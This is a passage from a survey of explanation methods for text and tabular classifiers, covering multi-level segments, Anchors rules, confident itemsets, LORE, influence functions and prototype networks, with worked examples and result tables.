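With a long text, a method can begin with large units and split only the ones that seem to matter. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does this with MExGen, a system for explaining models that write summaries or answer questions. MExGen first turns the model's output into a number, such as the probability of the original summary, so that the same methods apply as for a classifier.

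MExGen uses a grammatical parser to divide the input into sentences, phrases and words. It scores the sentences, splits a few of them into phrases or words, keeps the rest whole and scores everything again. The number of model runs is proportional to the number of units. For an article with 40 sentences of 25 words, at ten runs per unit, scoring every word would take 10,000 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 400, and splitting the top three into words leaves 112 units, which take another 1,120.

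Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the explanations by removing the highest-scoring parts, up to a fifth of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. MExGen's version of LIME did better than PartitionSHAP on all five combinations of model and dataset, by 1.0 to 4.0 points on their scale. Simple leave-one-out scores on MExGen's units also did better than PartitionSHAP on three of the five, so some of the advantage probably came from the units rather than the scoring.

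A survey of 88 machine learning practitioners found no significant preference between sentence-level explanations and ones that mixed levels. Boyle and colleagues point out that the method can also miss an important phrase, because it never splits a sentence with an unremarkable score.

### Segments that the user draws

Boyle and colleagues' tool, CafGa, lets the user decide where the units begin and end. It can divide a text into words, sentences or paragraphs, and the user can then make any run of words a separate segment. CafGa scores the segments with KernelSHAP. For each altered text, it samples ten answers from the language model and records how many meet a condition, such as containing "no".

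In one example, a model advised a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. The two relevant sentences received high scores, but sentence-level scores couldn't show whether the model had used the fact that the restaurant serves nothing else. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" from the rest of their sentence. These phrases received high scores, and the explanation's fidelity score, which measures how quickly the output changes as the top segments are removed or restored, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

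Boyle and colleagues then ran a two-stage study. Ten people, six of them with machine learning experience, used CafGa to make explanations for five kinds of task, from the sentiment of reviews to questions about long articles. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users rated its ease of use 5.0 and the novices rated it 3.0. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the model, with average ratings of 5.8 and 6.3.

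In the second stage, four experts compared ten sets of three explanations: one that a participant had made with CafGa, one from MExGen and one from PartitionSHAP. They chose the CafGa explanation as the most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. CafGa did best on questions that require several facts, where the experts chose it 75% of the time.

This evidence is thin because it comes from four people making about 40 choices, and the study didn't test whether the explanations helped them predict the model's answers. People who draw their own segments may also separate the phrases they already believe are important, and other readers may prefer the result because they share that belief. CafGa shows fidelity scores partly to guard against this. Boyle and colleagues concede that the check is somewhat circular, since both the explanation and the score come from removing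 text.

### Learned masks

A neural network can also learn which words to group into units. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) presents a method that sorts the words of two sentences into groups and learns which groups to keep, so that related words are kept or removed together.

In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to produce a mask, which gives each token a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying a token's internal representation by that number weakens its influence without changing its meaning. The training rewards masks that preserve the correct classification and whose inverses leave the classifier uncertain. It also limits how much of the input the mask may keep and penalises large differences between the mask values of neighbouring tokens. This last penalty produces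 continuous stretches instead of scattered tokens.

Berman and colleagues tested the method on DNA sequences of about 250 tokens, not on ordinary text. With every genus weighted equally, the classifier identified the correct genus for 71.7% of the full sequences, 69.9% with the mask applied and 5.7% with the mask inverted. Generating masks for 103,638 sequences took 20 minutes, after almost 16 hours of training. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each of the three levels of classification (genus and two broader groups), so the same job would have taken about three months.

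The stretches were easy to see but long. An average sequence had 3.4 of them, each about 51 tokens long, so the mask highlighted roughly two thirds of the input. When Berman and colleagues rounded the mask to zeros and ones, as a plain highlight would show it, accuracy fell to 40.9%, so some of the information was evidently in the intermediate values.

### Pairs of phrases from two texts

The argument against single words is strongest for classifiers that compare two texts. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) gives the example of "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", which contradict each other. Pairs of words, rather than any single word, are the reasons for that label: "women" with "men", and "running" with "walking".

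Scoring every possible pair of phrases would take far too many runs, so Ray Choudhury and colleagues build the phrases from scores for pairs of tokens:

1. Score each pair of tokens that has one token in each text. They used the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on each of the others, but other scores would work.
2. Treat the tokens as points in a network and the scores as the strengths of the links between them.
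3. Run the Louvain algorithm, a method for finding communities in social networks, to find clusters of strongly linked tokens.
4. Within each cluster, join neighbouring tokens into spans, and pair the spans from one text with those from the other.
5. Score each pair of spans from the links between its tokens.

The spans don't always match real phrases, because the procedure has no information about where phrases start or end. In tests, keeping only the top three pairs was often enough to preserve the model's prediction. But removing those pairs lowered the model's confidence less than removing phrases chosen wholly or partly at random.

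### A comparison of tokens, token pairs and span pairs

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans as units of explanation. They used two datasets, SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and FEVER (whether the evidence supports a claim), and two language models, BERT and BART. For each unit they computed scores from Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, which makes 12 comparisons in all.

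A pair of spans covers more text than a single token, so simply comparing the top three units would favour spans. Sun and colleagues therefore counted the distinct tokens in the top span pairs, allotted the same number to the other explanations, and then measured four properties.

Faithfulness had two parts. Comprehensiveness is how often the prediction changes when the highlighted tokens are removed, and sufficiency is how often it stays the same when only those tokens remain. Single tokens were the most comprehensive in 7 of the 12 comparisons and token pairs in the other 5. Span pairs were the most sufficient in 7 comparisons and single tokens in 3.

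The table gives the other three properties, averaged over the three scoring techniques. Agreement is how well the ranking of tokens matches what people marked, out of 100. Simulatability is how much the explanation improves a second model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, when it predicts the first model's output. Complexity is the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few units have most of the weight.

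| Measure | Dataset and model | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (higher is better) | SNLI, BERT | 74.6 | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| | FEVER, BERT | 58.7 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| | SNLI, BART | 70.0 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| | FEVER, BART | 56.4 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| Simulatability gain (higher is better) | SNLI, BERT | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| | FEVER, BERT | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| | SNLI, BART | 5.2 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
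| | FEVER, BART | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | SNLI, BERT | 1.88 | 1.82 | 1.75 |
| | FEVER, BERT | 2.52 | 3.11 | 2.63 |
| | SNLI, BART | 1.92 | 2.39 | 1.82 |
| | FEVER, BART | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.71 |

Span pairs lead in most rows, but the agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look. Randomly chosen span pairs scored 77.0, 67.5, 70.0 and 69.5 in the same four settings, so the explanations' span pairs were clearly better only for BART on SNLI. Presumably people had marked so many of the words that almost any selection would match. A stricter test measures whether the explanation pairs the same pieces of text as people did. On that test, span pairs beat token pairs in all 12 comparisons and random span pairs in 11.

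The simulatability result also needs cautious interpretation because the predictor was another language model, not a person. Span pairs gave the largest gain in 10 of the 12 comparisons in the published tables (the text says 9), although the largest single gain, 8.3 points, came from single tokens. These figures are for explanations marked inside the text with symbols. When Sun and colleagues listed the explanation after the text instead, span pairs still did best in all six comparisons for BART but in only two of the six for BERT.

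### Words that did nothing

Sun and colleagues attribute the poor comprehensiveness of span pairs to tokens that make a phrase readable without contributing to the prediction. Because every explanation had the same number of tokens, each such token took the place of one that might have affected the prediction. These tokens may also explain the good sufficiency scores, since a model can use a coherent phrase better than scattered tokens.

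The running example has the same problem. If the units are "The food was", "not bad" and "in fact good", their Shapley values are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The words "in fact" have no effect, but they appear in a phrase that gets half the credit. A reader could easily conclude that the classifier responds to emphasis.

The unit "not bad" is misleading in a different way, because it suggests that the classifier recognises the phrase. The classifier's output would be the same if the two words were at opposite ends of the review. Splitting the phrases and scoring their words again, as MExGen does, would show that "in fact" is irrelevant. It would not show that the classifier ignores word order, because deleting words never rearranges the ones that are left.

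## The case for if-then rules

If an explanation gives "not" a positive weight in one review, a reader has to guess whether "not" will also have a positive weight in the next. An if-then rule includes the conditions under which it applies, so the reader can check whether they hold. This was the main argument for rules in *Anchors* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who had introduced LIME two years earlier. In their example, LIME gave "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad". A reader who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would get the prediction wrong. The corresponding rules are that the prediction is positive if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", and negative if it contains both "not" and "good".

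Even when weights describe a classifier well near one input, people don't know how near another input has to be for the weights to apply, a problem called unclear coverage. With if-then rules, people also don't have to add up weights. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, add that these rules are often closer to the way experts in a field reason. But Sarpong and Commey note that an anchor has no number for each feature, so a reader can't tell which of its conditions matters most.

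### Precision and coverage

An anchor for an input x is a set of conditions A that x meets and that almost always keep the prediction the same, whatever happens to the rest of the input. Its precision is

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets A ),

where z is a randomly altered copy of x. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95, unless the user sets another threshold. Its coverage is the probability that an altered copy meets A when nothing forces it to.

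Many rules may pass the precision threshold. A rule that repeats the whole input always does, but it is useless because it applies to hardly any other input. Anchors therefore searches for the rule with the largest coverage that passes. The default software for text searches for the shortest one instead, since short rules tend to apply more often and measuring coverage requires a collection of texts.

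Precision depends on how the method alters the copies. For text, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin replaced words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the public software uses a simpler method by default. Each occurrence of a word outside the rule has an independent 50% chance of being replaced with the token "UNK". The software can also use a language model to choose replacements, but in one of their tests this made it ten times slower and the anchors longer.

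For tabular data, Anchors keeps the conditions in the rule fixed and draws the remaining columns together from real data, so those columns keep their usual relations to each other, unlike in LIME's altered rows.

### How Anchors finds a rule

A review with 30 words has over a billion possible rules, so Anchors builds them up step by step:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everything.
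2. Make candidates by adding one condition, such as the presence of one word.
3. Estimate the precision of each candidate by running the classifier on altered copies that meet it.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest precision.
5. If any of them clearly passes the threshold, record the one with the largest coverage.
6. Extend the ten candidates by another condition and repeat. Drop any candidate with less coverage than the recorded rule, because further conditions can only reduce coverage. Stop when there are no candidates left.

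The third step takes most of the computation. Testing every candidate on the same number of copies would waste many runs on poor ones. Anchors therefore treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on each candidate's precision. To find the single best candidate, it would spend the next runs on the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound, until the rival's upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the leader's lower bound. Finding the ten best works in a similar way. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

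Ribeiro and colleagues used anchors to explain classifiers made of 400 decision trees. For one person in the Adult data, the anchor for a predicted income over $50,000 was living in the United States, being married and working more than 45 hours a week. In a loan dataset, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for the classifier to predict a bad loan, but for scores between 649 and 699 the anchor also included the size of the loan. One anchor for predicting that a released prisoner would be rearrested included being male and black. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that this classifier would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

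### Why "not" and "bad" vanish

The three-word classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". In "The food was not bad, in fact good", each word outside the rule survives with probability 1/2, which gives these precisions:

| Rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.625 |
| food | 0.625 |
| not | 0.75 |
| bad | 0.75 |
| good | 1 |
| not, bad | 1 |

For the rule {not}, for example, the copy is positive if "good" survives (probability 1/2) or if "good" disappears and "bad" survives (probability 1/4), which gives a total of 3/4. Only {good} and {not, bad} pass the threshold, and {good} is shorter.

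Lopardo and colleagues proved that Anchors chooses {good} for this classifier at any threshold. The proof is for an idealised version that tries every rule, keeps the shortest ones that meet the threshold and picks the most precise of those. They also ran the real software 100 times on each of four reviews that met both a shorter and a longer condition, and it always chose the shorter.

The explanation therefore leaves out "not" and "bad", although they would keep the review positive without "good". Lopardo and colleagues find this satisfying, since Anchors is meant to find a small sufficient rule. It also avoids a mistake that readers of the Shapley values could easily make, which is to expect a negative label once "good" is removed. Someone who sees {good} would know only that the rule no longer applies after the removal.

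### A word that disappears when repeated

The same paper proves a stranger result. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is {very, good}, as it should be. Now suppose "very" occurs m times. The rule {good} fails only on copies that have lost every "very", so its precision is

1 − (1/2)ᵐ.

With four occurrences this is 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375, below the threshold. With five it is 1 − 1/32 ≈ 0.969, so {good} passes and "very" disappears from the explanation. Lopardo and colleagues saw the same switch, with some noise, in 100 runs of the real software.

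The classifier still requires "very", so a reader who relied on the rule {good} would wrongly predict that "Food is good" is positive. The precision of 0.969 is correct for the altered copies, but nearly all of those still contain "very", and the figure does not apply to the reviews that people write. Even with a stricter threshold of 0.99, the rule omits "very" once a review contains the word seven times. LIME avoids this problem by deleting all occurrences of a word together.

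In a comparison of methods, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues rate rules high and attributions low on stability, the degree to which similar inputs get similar explanations. The high rating seems too generous for anchors, since a fifth "very" in this example can halve the explanation.

Rules and weights differ less for linear classifiers. Lopardo and colleagues showed that, to a close approximation, Anchors ranks words by their coefficient times their rarity in the corpus, then adds them from the top until the rule meets the precision threshold. It never includes words that count against the prediction. The anchor is therefore essentially a list of the highest-weighted words.

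They tested this on logistic regression by comparing each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. The average overlap (shared words divided by all words in either set) was 0.69 for restaurant reviews but only 0.32 for IMDB film reviews. Among predictions with a probability below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82 and 0.59, respectively. For neural networks, where they used gradients instead of coefficients, the overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 over all predictions.

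The overlap is lower for confident predictions because many rules pass the threshold, and the software does not always choose the most precise one. In the running example, if a review contains "good" four times and "not" and "bad" once each, even the irrelevant rule {food} has a precision of 0.953. The idealised version would still choose {good}, and Lopardo and colleagues proved that it never includes a word the classifier ignores. The default software has no such guarantee, and in one test it sometimes included "indie", a word the classifier gave no weight.

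### Where the intervals fall

For tabular data, a rule can only use the boundaries the software sets. Suppose a classifier approves loans for incomes above $42,000 and ignores every other column. The software splits income at $30,000, $50,000 and $70,000, and each interval contains a quarter of the applicants, spread evenly within it. For an applicant earning $45,000, the best condition on income is "above $30,000", which has a precision of only 0.8.

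The search then has to add other columns, such as education or occupation, which can raise the precision only because people with certain degrees or jobs tend to earn more. The resulting rule is long and full of columns that the classifier doesn't use. With a cut at $42,000, the rule would be "income above $42,000" and would have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 60%.

Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, compared five ways of placing the cuts. Anchors already offered quartiles, deciles and an entropy method, which separates the predicted classes as cleanly as possible. Delaunay added k-means clustering, which groups nearby values, and MDLP, which looks for the smallest number of intervals that separate the classes. The table gives the results for logistic regression on the Adult and Titanic survival data. The F1 score combines precision with coverage, where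 coverage is divided by its highest possible value for the predicted class.

| Cuts | Titanic: F1 | Titanic: conditions per rule | Adult: F1 | Adult: conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartiles | 0.42 | 3.5 | 0.98 | 6.4 |
| Deciles | 0.33 | 4.7 | 0.66 | 7.9 |
| Entropy | 0.42 | 3.5 | 0.66 | 8.2 |
| k-means | 0.42 | 4.2 | 0.66 | 9.2 |
| MDLP | 0.93 | 2.6 | 0.96 | 8.0 |

MDLP had the best average rank across five datasets for all four types of classifier. Delaunay attributes this to MDLP using the classifier's own labels and creating few intervals. But quartiles did best on the Adult data, where MDLP scored only about 0.66 for two of the four classifiers. The Titanic scores need some caution because they are identical for all four classifiers, and Delaunay explains such matches only for the artificial datasets. Even so, the choice of cuts clearly had a large effect. On the Adult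 data, even the lowest average rule length was more than six conditions.

### Rules about absent words

A prediction can depend on words that a text lacks. The three-word classifier labels the review "The food was bad" negative because the review contains neither "good" nor "not". No rule about the words in the review can express this. Deleting words from the review never makes the prediction positive, so {food}, {was} and even the empty rule all have a precision of 1.

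Delaunay extended Anchors to rules about absent words, known as pertinent negatives. The method collects up to 20 words that often occur next to the words of the text, then makes altered copies of the text by adding some of them instead of removing words. For a tweet about getting caught in a downpour, one rule was that the tweet contains "downpour" and does not contain "caring". The candidates exclude very common function words, which could be a problem for the running example because standard lists of such words include "not".

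Delaunay tested the method on ten texts from each of two datasets. On tweets, where the classifier predicted one of 20 emojis, its F1 scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for ordinary anchors that mask words and 0.56 to 0.85 for those that replace them. On movie reviews, masking did best, with scores from 0.98 to 1, while rules with absent words scored between 0.79 and 0.98. Replacement did worst there because one new word could change the meaning of a review, which led to long rules with little coverage.

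These scores are not fully comparable because each method measures precision and coverage on the altered copies it makes. Adding a few words may simply change the prediction less often than removing half of them. The rules for tweets were also long, averaging four to nine conditions depending on the classifier. Delaunay left combining both kinds of altered copies for later work.

### Confident itemsets

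Rules don't have to come from altered copies. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, look for patterns in real data that the classifier has labelled. Their method, CIE, works on texts and tables:

1. Run the classifier on the dataset and group the texts or rows by predicted class.
2. Treat each word, or each column with its value, as an item. The user chooses the ranges for numerical columns.
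3. Keep the items whose confidence for a class reaches a minimum, such as 0.7.
4. Combine them into pairs, triples and so on, keeping a combination only if it and all its parts reach the minimum.
5. To explain a prediction, list the confident itemsets that occur in the input, and add up their confidence for each class.

Confidence appears to be how often the classifier assigns the class to inputs that contain the itemset. The published formula, P(itemset | class) / P(itemset), gives a different quantity that can exceed 1, but none of the confidence values in the examples do.

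One classifier sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, and it correctly predicted a location for "Where is Mile High Stadium?". CIE listed "where" (0.89), "stadium" (0.67) and the two together (1.0) in favour of a location, and "mile" (0.67) in favour of a count, so the user also sees evidence for a competing class. In another question, the word "mountain" in a song title led the classifier to predict a mountain, and the explanation identified that word.

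Using real data avoids unnatural texts, but it can only show which words co-occur with a prediction. Suppose 90% of reviews with "delicious" also contain "good". The three-word classifier labels that 90% positive, so "delicious" has a confidence of at least 0.9 even though the classifier doesn't use it. Anchors' altered copies can contain one word without the other, so the idealised version would never include "delicious".

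Moradi and Samwald asked 20 researchers and postgraduates in AI and related fields to rate explanations from CIE, LIME and MUSE, a method that builds if-then rules from frequently occurring values. Each person saw 18 predictions and scored the explanation from 1 to 5 on its size, its relevance, how easy it was to understand and how well it let them infer the classifier's logic.

| Predictions rated | CIE | LIME | MUSE |
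|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.24 |
| Tables | 3.49 | 2.91 | 2.24 |
| All | 3.41 | 2.83 | 1.74 |

Participants said they liked CIE's short itemsets and its simple measure of strength. MUSE also uses rules but came last, so the if-then form alone can't explain the result. The best-rated explanations also included numbers, which anchors lack. Size was one of the criteria, which favours short explanations. These ratings are also opinions, since participants didn't have to predict what the classifier would do.

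### Inputs that the rule does not cover

The main objection to sufficient rules is that they give no information about inputs that don't meet their conditions. For classifiers made of decision trees, a single anchor covered on average about 5% of the test data on rearrests and 10% of the Adult data. The rule for a borderline case can be even narrower. In an example from the *Anchors* paper, the model gave a man in the Adult data a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, age range, education and occupation. The anchor showed little except that almost any change would alter the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be preferable in such cases.

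Ribeiro and colleagues reply that limited coverage is better than unclear coverage, because people who know that a rule doesn't apply can avoid guessing. They tested this with simulated and real users, comparing anchors with LIME. They also showed that a set of rules can cover much more than a single rule. On the rearrest data, ten anchors chosen to maximize coverage applied to about half the cases. When a set is used, two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same input, though Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely.

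Rules that must meet a higher precision threshold cover fewer cases. *ReasonX* (2026) found this for anchors when it compared them with its own rules on 100 test cases.

*ReasonX* takes its rules from a decision tree that imitates the classifier. These rules were longer on average than anchors, but more precise and more general, and they took between a tenth and a hundredth of the time to compute. The anchors method always returned a rule, but the tree sometimes gave none that was certain enough.

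Some researchers want rules with no exceptions. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) objects that Anchors guarantees neither that a rule is correct nor that it is as short as possible. It gives the example of a flower that a classifier labelled versicolor, for which the anchor was "sepal width of at most 3.0 and petal length above 1.5". That rule looks doubtful, because most flowers of another species in the dataset, virginica, also meet both conditions. But rules that always hold are often too large to be practical, as *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) notes, which is a reason to accept a few exceptions.

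Another reply is to add rules for the opposite prediction. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, do this for tables with a method called LORE:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines rows, produces rows near the explained one. It aims for half with the same prediction and half with the opposite one.
2. LORE fits a small decision tree to the classifier's predictions for these rows.
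3. The path that the explained row follows through the tree becomes the rule.
4. The paths to the opposite prediction that require the fewest changes become counterfactual rules.

In one example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The bank denies the loan if the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and wants more than 5,000. Under one counterfactual rule, the bank grants the loan to applicants over 25 who want 5,000 or less. Under another, it grants the loan to applicants with a clerical job and a car.

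Guidotti and colleagues also criticize Anchors for making users choose a precision level, which LORE does not require. But LORE's rules are only certain to hold for the small tree, so how well they describe the classifier depends on how closely the tree imitates it.

For the three-word classifier, the counterfactual rules include the two words that the anchor left out. If each of the three words is a yes/no column, a tree can reproduce the classifier exactly by testing for "good" first, then "not", then "bad". The rule for "The food was not bad, in fact good" is again {good}. The counterfactual rules are that a review is negative if it lacks both "good" and "not", or if it has "not" but lacks both "good" and "bad". Together, the three rules cover every review except those with "not" and "bad" but without "good".

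## The case for similar cases and prototypes

Weights and rules describe an input through its own words or columns. An explanation can instead point to another case that the classifier treats the same way, such as an earlier loan applicant or a review from the training data. The reader then judges the prediction by comparing the two cases.

*Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) argues for using this approach with tabular data. It draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory that people categorize things by comparing them with a typical member, not by working out where the category ends. Doctors, for example, compare a patient with a mental picture of how a disease usually presents.

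Karolczak and Stefanowski also think long lists of weights overload people. A reader has to balance dozens of competing columns, while working memory holds only about seven items. They believe many non-experts respond by trusting the output without checking it. Recognising a familiar case takes less effort, and they expect an odd match to make the reader look more closely.

Their remaining argument is geometric. If each column of a table is an axis, each row is a point. Weights on columns show which axes matter. Counterfactual explanations show where the boundary between the classes lies. Prototypes show whether the row lies in the region of cases like those the classifier learned from (the data "manifold"). The other explanations can miss this. For example, a counterfactual may cross the boundary by describing a 10-year-old with a PhD. Karolczak and Stefanowski leave rules out of this scheme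 because rules only approximate the boundary with box-shaped regions.

Karolczak and Stefanowski present an argument without an experiment or a new method, and they concede that the cognitive benefits "remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings". They cite a study in which people preferred examples to attributions, but it covered images, text and audio, not tables. The geometric argument also needs a qualification, because some training case is always the closest, however strange the input is. The closest case is evidence that the input is familiar only if the reader can also see how close it is and how close such cases usually are.

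### Four kinds of example

Researchers use "example" and "prototype" for several different units:

- Representative examples are whole texts or rows that stand for a class or a dataset.
- Nearest neighbours are the training cases most similar to the input.
- Influential examples are the training cases whose removal would change the prediction most.
- Prototypical parts are text fragments, or a few columns with particular values, that are typical of a class.

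MMD-Critic chooses a small set of representative examples whose distribution resembles that of the whole dataset. It also chooses "criticisms", cases that the set represents poorly. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) note in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* that such methods struggle when a table has many irrelevant columns. Whole rows can also overload the reader, who would have to compare 500 values to understand one example from a table with 500 columns. Showing the examples also raises privacy problems if they are real patients or borrowers.

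The nearest neighbours depend on how the software measures similarity. Suppose it uses straight-line distance in years of age and dollars of income, and the applicant is 45 and earns $50,000. A 20-year-old earning $50,500 then counts as four times closer than a 46-year-old earning $52,000. Counting shared words can mislead too. "The food was bad, in fact awful" shares six of the eight words in "The food was not bad, in fact good", but the three-word classifier labels the first sentence negative.

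One remedy is to measure similarity using the numbers the classifier computes internally for each input. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) compared several measures with tests including whether the results depended on the model at all and whether the most similar case belonged to the same class. Some measures failed these minimal requirements. The best one compared gradients, counting two cases as similar if training on them would push the model's parameters in similar directions.

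### Training examples that influenced the prediction

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so they estimated the effect with a technique from statistics. For an input x and a training example z,

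change in loss on x without z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The loss L measures the model's error on one example, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H contains the second derivatives of the average loss over all n training examples and describes how strongly those examples constrain the parameters. A positive result means that training without z would increase the error on x, so z was helpful.

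The estimate is most accurate when one example makes little difference to the model. For a model that predicts the average of the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4, the method estimates that removing the 4 would lower the prediction from 1 to 0.25, but the prediction would actually fall to 0. With 1,000 numbers, the estimated change would be only 0.1% too small.

Influential examples may not resemble the input. Examples have more influence when the model fits them poorly or when they pull the parameters in a direction that the other data constrain only weakly. In one of Koh and Liang's image tests, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were pictures of dogs.

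Koh and Liang's example with tabular data shows that influence can help find the cause of errors when weights don't. They trained a classifier on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Before training, they removed 20 children under 10 who had not returned, which left four, three of whom had. The classifier then made errors on many other children. The cause wasn't clear from its coefficients, because 14 of the 127 columns had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Koh and Liang also calculated how changes to those four rows would affect the error, and found that the "child" column contributed a lot to their influence.

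Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on two text classifiers built on the language model BERT, each trained on 10,000 examples. One classified sentiment and the other judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers removed a tenth of the training examples, retrained the classifier and measured the average change in its confidence in its original predictions.

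| Examples removed | Sentiment | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| Most opposed | +0.2% | +2.0% |
| Least influential | −1.3% | +1.0% |
| Random | −1.7% | +0.1% |

The supportive examples clearly mattered. But this test removed 1,000 examples at a time, and a reader would see only a few, so it doesn't confirm the influence of any single example.

For sentiment classification, influential training examples and word highlights largely agreed. For sentence pairs they disagreed, and the examples were more informative. In one case, the classifier correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training examples that most supported this judgment were pairs whose second sentence mostly repeated words from the first, such as "Because you're having fun" paired with itself. This suggests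 that the classifier relied on shared words, which would be hard to see from highlights on single words.

Influence functions are slow and their accuracy is uncertain. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on a graphics processor to score 10,000 training examples for one input. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) gives the computation required as one reason why few people had adopted such methods, and examines whether simple similarity measures would do as well. The theory also assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (2025) says researchers are still studying whether influence functions suit deep networks, and *Under the Influence* (2026) attempts to test whether they recover the effects they are supposed to measure.

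Influence also differs from the other units in that it concerns how the classifier came to be the way it is. The three-word classifier has no influential examples, because its rule was never learned from data.

### How a prototype network classifies

A prototype network makes the comparison with stored cases part of the classification itself. Hase and Bansal built one for movie reviews and one for the Adult data. It works as follows:

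1. A neural network g turns the input x into a list of numbers, g(x).
2. The model compares g(x) with each stored prototype p, which is a list of the same length. Their similarity is exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²), which is 1 if the two are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart.
3. The score of each class is the similarity of its closest prototype.
4. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

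Hase and Bansal used 40 prototypes per class for the reviews and 20 for the Adult data.

Four prototypes are enough to reproduce the three-word classifier. Let g(x) be a list of three numbers. The first is 1 if the review contains "not", the second is 1 if it contains "bad", and the third is 2 if it contains "good". Each number is 0 if its word is absent. For the review "The food was not bad, in fact good", g(x) is (1, 1, 2).

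| Prototype | Class | Vector | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was good | positive | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 0.135 |
| The service was not bad | positive | (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.018 |
| The room was bad | negative | (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 0.007 |
| We did not stay | negative | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.007 |

The positive class scores 0.135 and the negative class 0.007, so the prediction is positive and the explanation is "The soup was good". The same four prototypes give the correct label for all eight combinations of the three words.

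This explanation is faithful to the last step of the computation because only the closest prototype counts. But it explains the prototype network, not an existing classifier. Hase and Bansal replaced the final layer of their original networks with prototypes, which lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 80.6% on reviews and from 83.5% to 81.9% on the Adult data.

### What a text network shows the user

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, present a prototype network called ProSeNet that uses the same similarity formula. Instead of taking only the closest prototype, it multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", it predicted a negative label and gave this explanation:

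| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for negative | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| good food but worst service | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

The first prototype has the same overall structure as the review, praise followed by a complaint, which a list of single words could not show.

A prototype is a list of numbers, so readers need a matching text to understand it. Every four passes through the training data, ProSeNet replaces each prototype with the encoding of the closest training sentence. It can also shorten the sentence by removing words, as long as the encoding stays close to the prototype. This cut the average length on restaurant reviews from 20.1 to 15.1 words without a significant change in accuracy. The training also penalises prototypes that are too close together, because many would otherwise be near-duplicates. ProSeNet classified 95.5%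 of the reviews correctly, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary network of the same type.

Ming and colleagues tested whether people saw the same resemblances as the model. Participants read a review and chose which of three prototypes expressed the most similar sentiment, or "none of the above". One was the model's closest prototype and the other two were random. After excluding questions where most people chose "none of the above", the model's prototype was the most popular choice on 61.8% of questions. This rose to 68.2% after Ming and colleagues revised 13 prototypes and deleted five. Individual participants agreed with the majority 66.7% of the time before these changes and 69.8% after.

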